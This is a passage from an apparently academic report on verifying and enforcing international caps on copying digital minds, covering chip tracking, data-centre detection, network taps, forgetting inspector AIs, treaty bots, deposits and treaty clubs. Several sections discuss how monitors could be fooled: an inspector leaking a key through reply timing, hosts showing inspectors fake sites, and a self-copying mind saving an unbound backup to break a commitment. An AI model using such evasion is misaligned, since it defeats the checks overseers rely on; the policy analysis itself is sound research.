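In one respect, limits on AI development may be easier to agree on than limits on copying. If every government believes that an untested system might escape control, each has a selfish reason not to build it. A government that secretly makes more copies of a system it already trusts may risk only getting caught. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that extra rules on creating AIs might be needed only for a critical period, until law enforcement can deal with systems that turn against people. A temporary limit would restrict governments less than a permanent cap on copies.

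They may be harder in another respect, because a new system could change the balance of power all at once, like the mountain pass in Fearon's model. Extra copies add to a power's strength gradually, so its rivals may have time to respond. A state that expected its rival to get a new system first would have less reason to trust a promise to wait.

### Why rivals might settle anyway

The best reason for optimism is that very rich powers may not care much about getting richer. Assadi reports an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that prosperity gives a power more to gain by robbing its neighbours, but also makes it more satisfied with what it has. Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger for people, because they value extra wealth less as they get richer.

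Suppose two powers share a total wealth of 100 and could fight over it, each with an even chance of winning. The winner would take everything, and the loser would be left with 1, enough to survive. If satisfaction rises by the same amount every time wealth doubles, each power would value the fight the same as a guaranteed 10, so it would accept any settlement that gave it more than 10 percent of the total. If total wealth grows to 10,000 and the loser is still left with 1, the fight is worth a guaranteed 100 to each, and each would accept anything over 1 percent. Greater wealth therefore widens the range of settlements that both sides would accept.

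Such powers could agree even if both were overconfident. If each believed it had a 70 percent chance of winning the original 100, it would still accept any share above about 25 percent, so an equal split would satisfy both. Powers that valued every unit of wealth equally would each demand about 70 percent, unless the cost of fighting was high enough to make them accept less.

Assadi warns that the argument rests on a fact about present-day human psychology, which may change. A copy clan that wants as many copies as possible could value its millionth planet as much as its first. The replication race would tend to favour such clans, so wealth might make agreement easier among today's powers but do little to help their successors agree.

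Powers that value extra resources differently could still make a deal. Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get far more out of each unit, or 99.99 percent to those minds and the rest to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would find the last option almost as good as giving everything to the digital minds. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as having everything, because even 0.01 percent would make them enormously rich. Both sides therefore have reason to accept it before they know who would win.

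This kind of deal would prevent a fight over shares, but it would not limit replication. The side with 99.99 percent could fill its share with copies until they were all poor. By then it would also be strong enough to take the humans' 0.01 percent, so the humans would have to rely on its promise not to.

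## How could breaches be detected and answered?

Powers can rely on each other's promises not to grow only if they would notice a breach in time to respond. If hardware doubles every month, they may have only a few weeks. But a building that runs a million copies of a digital mind may look the same from the outside as one that forecasts the weather. Inspectors would therefore have to watch what the copies depend on, mainly chips, chip factories, electricity and cooling.

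### What could inspectors see?

| Cap on | What inspectors could watch | What a cheat could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip factories, shipments, chips in data centres | Chips bought before the treaty, small sites |
| Energy use | Power stations, grid connections, waste heat | Small sites that look like ordinary businesses |
| Copies | Nothing directly, though hardware and energy set an upper limit | Extra copies on declared machines |
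| Territory | Rocket launches | What a spacecraft does after it leaves |

Waste heat is a useful sign because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. A power with its own generators can keep its consumption off the public grid, but it still has to get rid of the heat. Launches are conspicuous too, since the satellites that warn of missile attacks can also see rockets. (Watching settlers around another star is a much harder problem.)

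A cap on copies is the hardest kind to verify. Suppose a digital mind needs 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts could then run 500,000 minds. If better software halved the power each mind needed, the same building could run a million without looking any different or using more electricity. A treaty would therefore be easier to verify if it capped hardware or energy instead.

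### How small a data centre could escape notice?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) examines how well outsiders could find secret data centres of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The last column below is this report's addition and again assumes 20 watts per mind.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Minds it could run |
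|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, also found on hospitals and hotels | 50,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 5,000 |

They cite a program for recognising data centres that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. They caution that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. They could not rule out a state hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

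Sales records give a rough limit on how much hardware could be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for.

A hidden stock of that size would not be decisive by itself. If two powers each declared 10 million chips and one hid another million, its lead would be 1.1 to 1. The danger is that the hidden stock might grow. If it doubled every month, it would pass 10 million in less than four months, but the cheater would need a hidden chip factory too.

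Such a factory would be very hard to build today. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only one, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret factories could not currently produce the best AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres.

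A growth treaty can tolerate some hidden computers if its members can watch all the factories that make advanced chips. This works only while the chips remain so difficult to make that few factories can produce them. An economy that could double its hardware every month would presumably have many more factories, so inspectors would lose their main advantage when they had the least time to respond.

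### What can inspectors check now?

Most of the recent work on verification concerns limits on training AI systems. Many of the same tools could help enforce a cap on copies, but few are ready.

Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Most of the other methods they considered would need years of research first. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

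| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Available now | Inspectors need access, and counting chips does not show what they are doing |
| Metering a site's electricity | Available now for rough checks | It cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| New devices attached to cables and servers | Perhaps several months of focused work | Nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined state |
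| New meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Existing chips would lack them |

The estimate for cables and servers comes from Harack and colleagues, and the one for built-in meters comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That paper rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. A project started now would put meters into widespread use in about five and a half to eight years. They would be worth having because they could count a chip's operations and so directly verify a cap on computing time.

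States could also rely on people to detect breaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three of them use whistleblowers, interviews with staff or national intelligence agencies, and these need the least preparation. The other three use features built into chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure such things as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

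Whistleblowers would be much less useful against a copy clan. A human government that runs a secret data centre must trust many different people to keep quiet, but a clan could staff the site entirely with copies of one loyal member.

A network tap would use a splitter to send part of the light in each cable to a recording device, which calculates a short code, called a hash, from the data passing through. The inspectors keep the hashes but not the data. Later they choose some of the hashes and require the owner to send the original data for those to a secure facility. If someone has altered the data, the hash will almost certainly not match. If it matches, the facility checks whether the activity followed the rules and reports only the result.

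In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a version in which neither side has to trust a processor the other might have tampered with. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the traffic. If they checked each hour of traffic with 1 percent probability, and a check always revealed a breach, someone who broke the rules for 300 hours would have about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection. But this system checks data entering and leaving a data centre. It could stop extra copies from selling their work to the outside world, but it might miss copies that ran entirely inside the building and communicated only with one another.

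Sensors on the chips might help detect some breaches. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. Current may help distinguish kinds of work, but it probably would not show whether a busy chip was running one fast mind or two slow ones.

Some tools for limiting training would not help to limit copying. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into small clusters (of 128, for example), with fast connections within each cluster and very slow ones between them. This would make it inefficient to train a large system across many clusters, but it would not limit how many minds each cluster ran.

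Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every copy of a deployed AI is difficult because inspectors must know everywhere it runs. They suggest keeping the files that contain the trained model inside a closely monitored data centre. For uploads, the equivalent would be guarding the scans from which others could make copies, but the theft of a single scan could defeat the system.

### The inspector that forgets

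Powers will not want rivals to look inside computers that hold military plans or valuable software. A human inspector cannot forget a secret on request, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind instead. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

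Rival powers could adapt this idea to a cap on copies. They would first agree on the inspector's code and on one question, such as whether a site was running more than a million minds. They would then start a fresh copy of the inspector with access to the site. Once it had answered yes or no, they would delete it or restore it to its state before the inspection.

The inspected power would have to trust that only the answer got out. A yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but an inspector built to leak could also encode a message in the timing of its replies. If it could choose among 1,024 moments, each reply would carry an extra ten bits of information, and 26 replies could leak a 256-bit encryption key. If the parties anticipated this channel, they could close it by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

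The other power would have to trust that the inspector had seen everything relevant. The host might show the inspector a harmless imitation of the site, conceal some machines or alter it while it was running. Bostrom and Shulman concede that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

Both sides also need to know that the published code is the code that is running. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for sensitive checks. They say, however, that it is infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and that the techniques that might do it would destroy the chip. They suggest making simple verification devices in older factories, under joint supervision. But an inspector as capable as a human mind might need the advanced chips that are hard to check.

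### Who should build a treaty bot?

An inspector only reports what it finds, but a treaty bot could also interpret and enforce the agreement. For example, it might decide whether a mind that a power had rebuilt from scratch counts as a new copy. Bostrom and Shulman expect that many such tasks would need AI at least as capable as a human. The powers would have to trust the bot before giving it any force, and a bot strong enough to overrule its makers might already be a singleton.

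Two parties to a treaty could jointly build a bot to enforce it and make the bot transparent to both. Bostrom and Shulman say this fails if either party cannot detect subtle traps or weaknesses that the other might introduce.

Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot, and the more capable one could inspect it and decide whether to accept it. The less capable party would then not have to find traps in its rival's work, and the rival would be better able to find any traps planted in the bot. This fails if the less capable party cannot design a bot good enough for the job.

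The second procedure has another weakness. The stronger party might find an honest mistake in the weaker party's design, keep quiet, and accept the bot because it knows how to defeat it. Both procedures seem more promising between parties of similar ability, so powers that want treaty bots should probably start before one of them gets far ahead.

An experiment in nuclear disarmament suggests that even reading code carefully may not be enough to detect a breach. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly does something else. Assadi describes the 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers.

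The organisers imagined two countries that had agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons. A detector would compare each object with a known warhead and give only a yes or no, so that inspectors learned nothing else about the weapon. Contestants had to write the detector's software so that it seemed to work in tests but would later accept objects that were not real warheads. A country using such software could get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material.

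The contest task resembles the digital inspector's, because in both cases the software sees secret information and gives a one-word answer. The contest shows that someone can hide a serious flaw in a program that people expect to read and test, but not how often a rival government with months to search would miss one. Assadi cites the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that the winning trick might not have worked in a language that lets programmers prove mathematically what their code does. But Heim adds that such proofs don't prevent people from misinterpreting a program they have written together. A treaty bot would also be far larger than the contest entries, so there would be much more code to read.

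### How large would a deposit have to be?

Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. One possible penalty is losing a deposit of the kind that Hovi and his collaborators proposed for environmental treaties. A third party would hold the money in escrow until the depositor had met its obligations. Assadi suggests that peace treaties could use the same method.

Better inspections allow smaller deposits. Suppose a power owns 100 units of wealth and could gain 5 by secretly running extra copies. If caught, it would keep the gain but lose its deposit. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, a deposit of 10 makes the expected loss equal to the gain, and anything larger should deter it. If the chance is only 10 percent, the deposit must exceed 50, which is half the power's wealth.

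A decisive lead changes the calculation. Suppose two powers own 100 each, including their deposits. One of them considers cheating and thinks it has a probability *q* of gaining a decisive lead before the other responds. If it succeeds, it takes everything and ends up with 200. If it fails, it loses its deposit *D* and keeps 100 − *D*. Honesty leaves it with 100, so a deposit deters it only if

200*q* + (1 − *q*)(100 − *D*) ≤ 100,

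which means that *D* must be at least 100*q* / (1 − *q*).

| Chance of a decisive lead | Deposit needed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 |
| 25 percent | 33 |
| 40 percent | 67 |
| 50 percent | 100 |
| 60 percent | 150 |

If the power's chance of success is 50 percent, it would have to deposit everything it owns. Above 50 percent, it could not afford a large enough deposit. If it is certain of success, it does not expect to lose the deposit at all.

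The table assumes that the power values every unit of wealth equally. A power that cares equally about each doubling of its wealth is easier to deter. With a 50 percent chance of success, it would need to deposit only 50, because doubling its wealth would matter no more to it than losing half. A clan that wants as many copies as possible would probably still need to deposit the full amounts in the table.

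The parties also need somebody to hold the deposits. Assadi notes that cryptographic escrow services already exist without a central institution, though their typical customers are criminals, such as ransomware gangs. He thinks they may become robust enough for use between states. Using them could make the deposits harder to seize, but losing a deposit would matter little to a power that had taken control of its rival's factories.

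Compliant powers would worry about false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accused such a power once every hundred years on average, and it forfeited a deposit of 33 units each time, it would lose an average of about a third of a unit a year. Ansari points out that no published study measures how often electricity monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Until inspectors know their error rates, powers may refuse to put down deposits large enough to deter breaches. Bostrom and Shulman hope that neutral AI systems could one day settle factual disputes, including whether someone has broken a treaty.

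### Could the response be automatic?

Some engineers propose building the response to a breach into the hardware. A chip would need a fresh digital licence at regular intervals and would stop or slow down without one. Ansari describes a scheme that would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. Another proposal would require a majority, or all, of a group of governments to approve each licence.

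If licences lasted a month and the cheater's hardware doubled monthly, the hardware could at most double before the existing licences expired. The other parties would only have to stop signing new licences, rather than invade anyone or wait for a court to act.

The cheater would try to remove the mechanism or make chips without it. Ansari says the technology still needs research and development, and considers it politically speculative because many states would refuse to let others switch off their computers. If digital minds ran on the chips, switching off a chip would also stop the people living on it. A state with a veto over its rival's licences could also use it to extort concessions when the rival had done nothing wrong. Requiring a majority would reduce this risk among many powers, but with only two powers there is no middle option between giving a state a veto and giving it none.

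Shutting down a whole site is simpler. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty had gathered all the relevant chips into monitored buildings, operators could cut the power to each building from a single point. Their analysis does not cover who would respond to a breach or how. A state that broke the treaty might have soldiers controlling access to the switch if the building were on its territory.

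### Could AIs prove that they will keep their promises?

Advanced AIs might not need outside enforcement if they could bind themselves to agreements. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, even when set against each other. According to Assadi, people who hold this kind of view expect AIs to change their own code so that they have to honour a commitment, then show others the code as proof.

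The idea works well for very simple programs. Suppose two powers each hand control of their copying to a program that can read the other power's program. Both programs contain the same rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep to the cap. Otherwise, copy freely." Both then keep to the cap. A power that substitutes a program allowing secret copying gains nothing, because the other program detects the difference and starts copying too. The cap holds without an enforcer or the prospect of many future dealings.

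This rule is too strict for real minds, since a difference of one character would end the agreement. A more flexible program could try to predict what the other will do. But if each program simulates the other, it must also simulate the other simulating it, and the process may never end. One solution from game theory is for each program to keep to the cap without running a simulation on a small, random fraction of occasions, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its choice. When two such programs meet, every chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so both always cooperate. If the fraction is 5 percent, the chain has 20 steps on average.

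Assadi doubts that real AIs will be so easy to read. If they resemble larger versions of present machine-learning systems, they may find their own code no easier to understand or change than we find our brains. He accepts that AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent to help them cooperate, but he thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

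Showing the code also does not prove that the machine is running it, so the other side would still have to verify the chips. And a mind that can copy itself could cheat by saving an unaltered backup, sincerely binding itself, passing every inspection, and having an accomplice start the backup later. The other side would have to verify that no unbound copy existed anywhere, which is much harder than reading the code of the copy it was shown.

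Yudkowsky may be right about minds far more capable than any that exist now, but a treaty could not safely depend on that yet. Powers could start with something smaller, such as a program of a few hundred lines that issued chip licences only while both sides stayed within a cap. They might be able to read the whole program, if they checked it more carefully than an ordinary one.

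## Can a club of major powers hold when outsiders grow?

An agreement can fail even if every party complies, because a power that never joined may keep growing. If the powers that hold most of the world's hardware capped their own copies, a small outsider could use the resources they left alone. Such a club would also be difficult to hold together when staying out is more profitable than joining.

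### When nobody wants to join or leave

Economists worked out what makes a club stable by studying cartels. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, call a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. In their model, members cut their output to raise the price. Outsiders sell at the higher price without cutting their own output, so they always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had already noticed this about mergers. He wrote that a merger's promoter can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

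Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied the same difficulty in treaties, which no third party can enforce. He found that when many countries share a resource, treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

An example with ten equal powers shows why. Suppose that a power loses 3.5 by restraining itself, and that its restraint gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. No power would do this alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. If *k* powers form a club and restrain themselves, each member gets a net *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*.

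| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Members of a club of three would lose by restraining themselves, so they would give up restraint and everyone would get 0. The smallest club that benefits its members has four. If one of the four left, the other three would give up restraint and the leaver's payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0, so no member wants to leave. No outsider wants to join either, because an outsider gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. A club of five is unstable because a member that leaves goes from 1.5 to 4 while the other four continue their restraint.

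The stable club produces a total gain of 26, compared with 65 if all ten powers showed restraint. With a hundred powers, the stable club would still have four members but would achieve only 4 percent of the possible gain. In one example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, the stable cartel has three members whether the industry has four firms or four thousand.

The less each member gives up by restraining itself, the smaller the stable club. If each gave up only 1.5, two powers could gain from restraint by themselves. The stable club would then have two members gaining 0.5 each, although all ten powers could have gained 8.5 each by restraining themselves together. Members stay only because the club would collapse if anyone left, and when they give up little, a very small club can survive.

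Members that look further ahead can sustain a larger club. Suppose one of eight members considers leaving. It would get 7 at first, but it may expect others to follow until only four members remain, which would leave it with 4. Since it gets 4.5 by staying, it stays. A club of eight would achieve four fifths of the possible gain. But this works only if the others would leave quickly. A power that expected them to take ten years might leave anyway, because it would get the higher payoff until they left.

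### Penalties for staying out

A penalty on outsiders can make a universal club stable. If all ten powers belong, each gets 6.5. A power that left would get 9 because the others would still be restraining themselves, so it would gain 2.5 by leaving. Any penalty above 2.5 makes leaving a loss, and if the threat works, the members never have to impose it.

The members themselves may have to impose the penalty on outsiders, and a small club cannot impose much. Suppose each member can reduce each outsider's payoff by 0.5. Four members impose a penalty of 2, too little to make anyone join. Six members impose a penalty of 3, so a seventh power does better by joining, and the pressure on the rest increases with each new member. A treaty could deal with this by taking effect only once enough powers had signed.

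In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed and modelled a climate club that would penalize non-members. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if it expects to gain.

For example, he considers whether the United States would join the other rich countries in a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Without tariffs, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside, because it would get most of the benefits of other countries' emissions cuts and pay for hardly any of its own. With a tariff of 4 percent, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of that change comes from the tariffs it could charge nonmembers, and the rest from avoiding the tariffs members would charge it.

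He ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent.

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| Any, without a tariff | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins if the tariff is 2 percent or more |
| $50 | Tariffs of 5 percent or more achieve over 90 percent of the possible gain |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

He also started the model with a coalition of the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without such tariffs, and the coalition collapsed every time.

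The club's failure at a carbon price of $100 is the result most relevant to a limit on copying. Cutting emissions gets much more expensive as the target rises, but the harm from the tariff stays the same, so at some point countries prefer to pay the tariff. A cap on copies would require powers to give up much of their growth, which seems closer to a carbon price of $100 than to one of $25.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because a change in trade law would forbid it. A power that had refused to limit its own growth might not respect that law. His argument also relies on small tariffs benefiting the countries that impose them. Many other sanctions hurt both sides, so members may be reluctant to keep them up for long. When Europe restricts Russian energy companies, for example, it pays more for energy.

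### When an outsider can overtake the club

Ignoring small outsiders is riskier in a replication race than in climate talks, because an outsider with a thousandth of the club's hardware may not stay small. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that climate negotiators should deal only with the twenty or so largest emitters, and that emissions would still fall if the talks broke up into two or three competing treaties. In a replication race, competing treaties could create rival clubs, each afraid to restrain itself while the others grew.

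Outsiders in a replication race can also take the resources that members leave unused. This is worse than the free-riding in the ten-power example, where an outsider only benefits from other powers' restraint. If four members each leave 10 units of energy untouched, an outsider may take all 40 and use them to run copies. The members' restraint then saves nothing and helps build a rival that may later threaten them.

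The club can respond by admitting the outsider, paying it, containing it or suppressing it.

**Admitting an outsider** shrinks the existing members' allowances. If ten powers divide a cap of 100 units equally, each has 10, and an eleventh member reduces this to about 9.1. Equal shares would also reward members for splitting up. A member that split into two nominally independent states would hold two of the eleven shares, or about 18 units, so the club would need a rule that a power's successors share its allowance. The longer the club waits to admit an outsider, the larger the allowance the outsider is likely to want. An outsider with 1 unit of hardware today might accept a cap of 5, but if its hardware doubles every year, it will have 8 units in three years and probably refuse.

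**Paying outsiders to join** can work in theory. The four founders in the example could pay each of the other six powers 2.5 to join. Each founder would then get 6.5 and pay 3.75, so it would keep 2.75 instead of 0.5. But each of the six would end up with 9, so every founder would rather be paid than pay. A power might even threaten to grow so that the club would pay it not to.

Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of his model partly because they make coalitions unstable. Suppose three countries divide a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, so no division is stable. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries from joining until their incomes reached a certain level. A growth club could similarly exempt small powers until they reached an agreed size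 per inhabitant. They would have less reason to resent the cap, and the club would know in advance when each one was due to stop growing.

**Containing the outsider** means denying it things such as trade, chips or technical knowledge. This works only if it slows the outsider's growth. Suppose losing access to the club's markets costs the outsider a fifth of its output, but it still grows faster than the members by 0.10 a year. It would make up the loss in about two years and three months, or in ten days if it doubled every month while the members stood still. Withholding chips or factory equipment would be more useful than a tariff, since the outsider could not double its hardware without them. But the members would have to give up their own sales to the outsider, and any one of them could make a fortune by breaking the embargo.

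**Suppressing an outsider** means destroying or seizing its hardware, or forcing it to accept inspectors. This could start a war, and if the outsider were a society of digital minds, destroying its computers would kill its population. The club would have to act while the outsider was still weak, when the outsider might have done nothing except refuse to sign. The club would also have to keep searching for other outsiders.

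### When suppression makes the club a singleton

A club of powers is not a singleton if its members can leave and defend themselves. Suppose ten equal powers promise to suppress anyone outside the club. A member that left would face the other nine. Unless that member could hold them off, the club would have become a singleton, even though every member kept its own army.

The club could avoid this by suppressing only those that exceeded the cap. A member could then leave, keep its weapons and stay within the limit. But the departing member would still need weapons good enough to deter the other nine, and a newcomer with equally good weapons could deter them too. A club that suppresses others therefore avoids becoming a singleton only if its members are well defended and newcomers are not. It would have to catch newcomers before they could defend themselves, and deny them the defences that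 each member insisted on keeping.

Assadi observes that international bodies generally have to rely on weak rewards and punishments, such as offering or refusing aid and access to markets. He says that if they became able to enforce their decisions directly, they would be a world government.

Bostrom adds that a stable alliance must prevent developments inside it from eventually overturning its constitution. He suggests that it might need separate tax codes for different kinds of mind, or a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds. A member that had to let its allies set such domestic rules would have little independence left.

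### Who the newcomers could be

A newcomer could be a foreign government, but it could also come from inside the club.

| Newcomer | How it escapes the limit | What founders could settle early |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded state | It never agreed to the limit | The terms on which it may join |
| Relocating firm | It moves its copies to a non-member | Controls on exporting hardware and trained minds |
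| Faction inside a member | It builds up its own hardware or takes over the government | Inspection of military and private sites |
| Unauthorized AI | It runs without any government's permission | Who may search for it and shut it down |
| New digital mind | It claims a share after the shares have been given out | What its creator must provide for it |

Excluded states are the easiest outsiders to anticipate, because the founders can list them. Firms are also easy to foresee, but hard to stop if even one country welcomes them. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning without a world government. A firm that wanted to clone people would so have few places to go. Copying digital minds would probably be far more profitable than cloning people, so a country would have more reason to host the firms that do it.

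Factions may cross national borders. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a superorganism with self-sacrificing members could spread across several states and survive action by any one of them. A club could then face an organisation that operates in every member state and is loyal to none. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that better coordination at a lower level can weaken coordination at a higher one. If firms find it easier to form cartels, for example, they may also find it easier to defeat attempts to regulate them.

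The founders could expect unauthorized AIs without knowing where or when one would appear. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to deal with such an AI without relying entirely on force. They think an AI whose makers failed to give it the intended goals may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety. If somebody saved a copy, society could compensate the AI later, when doing so was safe. An AI that believed this promise would have more reason to accept being shut down, though the promise would matter little to an AI that expected to win.

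The club has the most control over new digital minds, since its members would create many of them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of existing people. A mind that wants a quiet life in a small virtual house is much easier to accommodate than one that wants a galaxy. However, each member might be tempted to create minds that would demand a larger share for its side, so the founders would have to agree on what new minds could claim before anyone created them.

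Some newcomers will surprise everyone. Assadi imagines somebody in the year 600 asking whether one state would ever control all of the Middle East and North Africa. That person would naturally have considered the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam, which began within a few decades. A club founded early would do better to write rules for anyone who runs more than a certain number of minds than to name the parties it expects to deal with. Such rules would apply to an unexpected newcomer, although the club would still need the strength to enforce them.

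### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 created a club with two classes of member. It recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the recognised powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Assadi describes how the agency gives countries help with nuclear power but withholds it from those it finds to be seeking weapons in breach of the treaty.

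In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, since many countries also relied on the protection of a nuclear ally or did not want a bomb. But about 190 states have joined it, nearly all of them in the lower class of members, who agree not to acquire nuclear weapons.

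The treaty has done much worse with determined newcomers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons anyway. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A member can leave with only three months' notice. Iraq stayed in and ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

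The fixed date also prevents the treaty from admitting a late nuclear power on the same terms as the original five. India could join only by giving up its weapons. In 2008, the countries that export nuclear materials made an exception for India, letting it buy fuel and reactors for civilian use although it had stayed outside the treaty. This was a practical way to deal with a newcomer too strong to suppress, but it also showed other countries that a state could build a bomb and later be allowed to buy nuclear technology anyway.

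A club limiting replication could survive fewer failures than the nuclear nonproliferation regime can. North Korea's weapons protect it from invasion, but they have not made it grow faster than the rest of the world. If an outsider used its extra hardware to build still more, one failure might be enough to ruin the club.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs and other ozone-damaging chemicals, brought in nearly every country by making it expensive to stay out. Members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-members and to stop buying certain products containing them, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs, but it would lose many of its customers and suppliers. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties that together used two thirds of the chemicals had ratified it, so the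 trade limits covered a large market from the start.

The protocol combined penalties with help for developing countries. Those that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to help them switch to substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. According to Nordhaus, Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found that very few had led countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and that the successful ones included penalties from outside the problem itself, such as limits on trade.

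Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that one of the banned chemicals was entering the air faster than it should have been, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years. No measurement comparable to air sampling, which anyone can do, would reveal secret copies.

The two treaties suggest different ways to treat outsiders. The nuclear treaty permanently divided its members into two classes, and new nuclear powers have rejected it. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and money, but all members would eventually follow the same rules. The Montreal approach seems the better model for a growth club, though the comparison is not entirely fair because companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A copy clan that wants more copies has no substitute for them, and a state that wants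 nuclear weapons for its security may not have one either.

American studies in the 1980s also suggested that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. In the ten-power example, this would mean that a power gave up less by restraining itself than the 1 it got back, so it would need no penalty or treaty. A power that stopped copying while the others continued would probably lose ground instead.

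### Would the club entrench today's powers?

A club of major powers would write the rules while it was strongest, and a cap based on present size would preserve its lead. A country that has 1 percent of the world's hardware because it is poor would be held at 1 percent for as long as the treaty lasted, although it did nothing to start the race. Digital minds created later would be even worse off, because they would have had no part in the negotiations. These outsiders could reasonably see the cap as a way for the leading powers to protect their advantage.

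The founders could answer by reserving shares for outsiders in the original agreement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for dividing the benefits of advanced AI, and consider the case for each plausible but weaker than the case for the one before:

- Everybody should have at least a fantastically good life.
- Everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them.
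- Humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of all resources, perhaps 10 percent, and distribute it broadly.

If the accessible universe holds about 10²¹ stars, the second level, a quadrillionth of the total, is a million stars. Giving that much to each of eight billion people would take only 0.0008 percent of the total. At the third level, if people divided the 10 percent equally, each would get 12,500 times as much.

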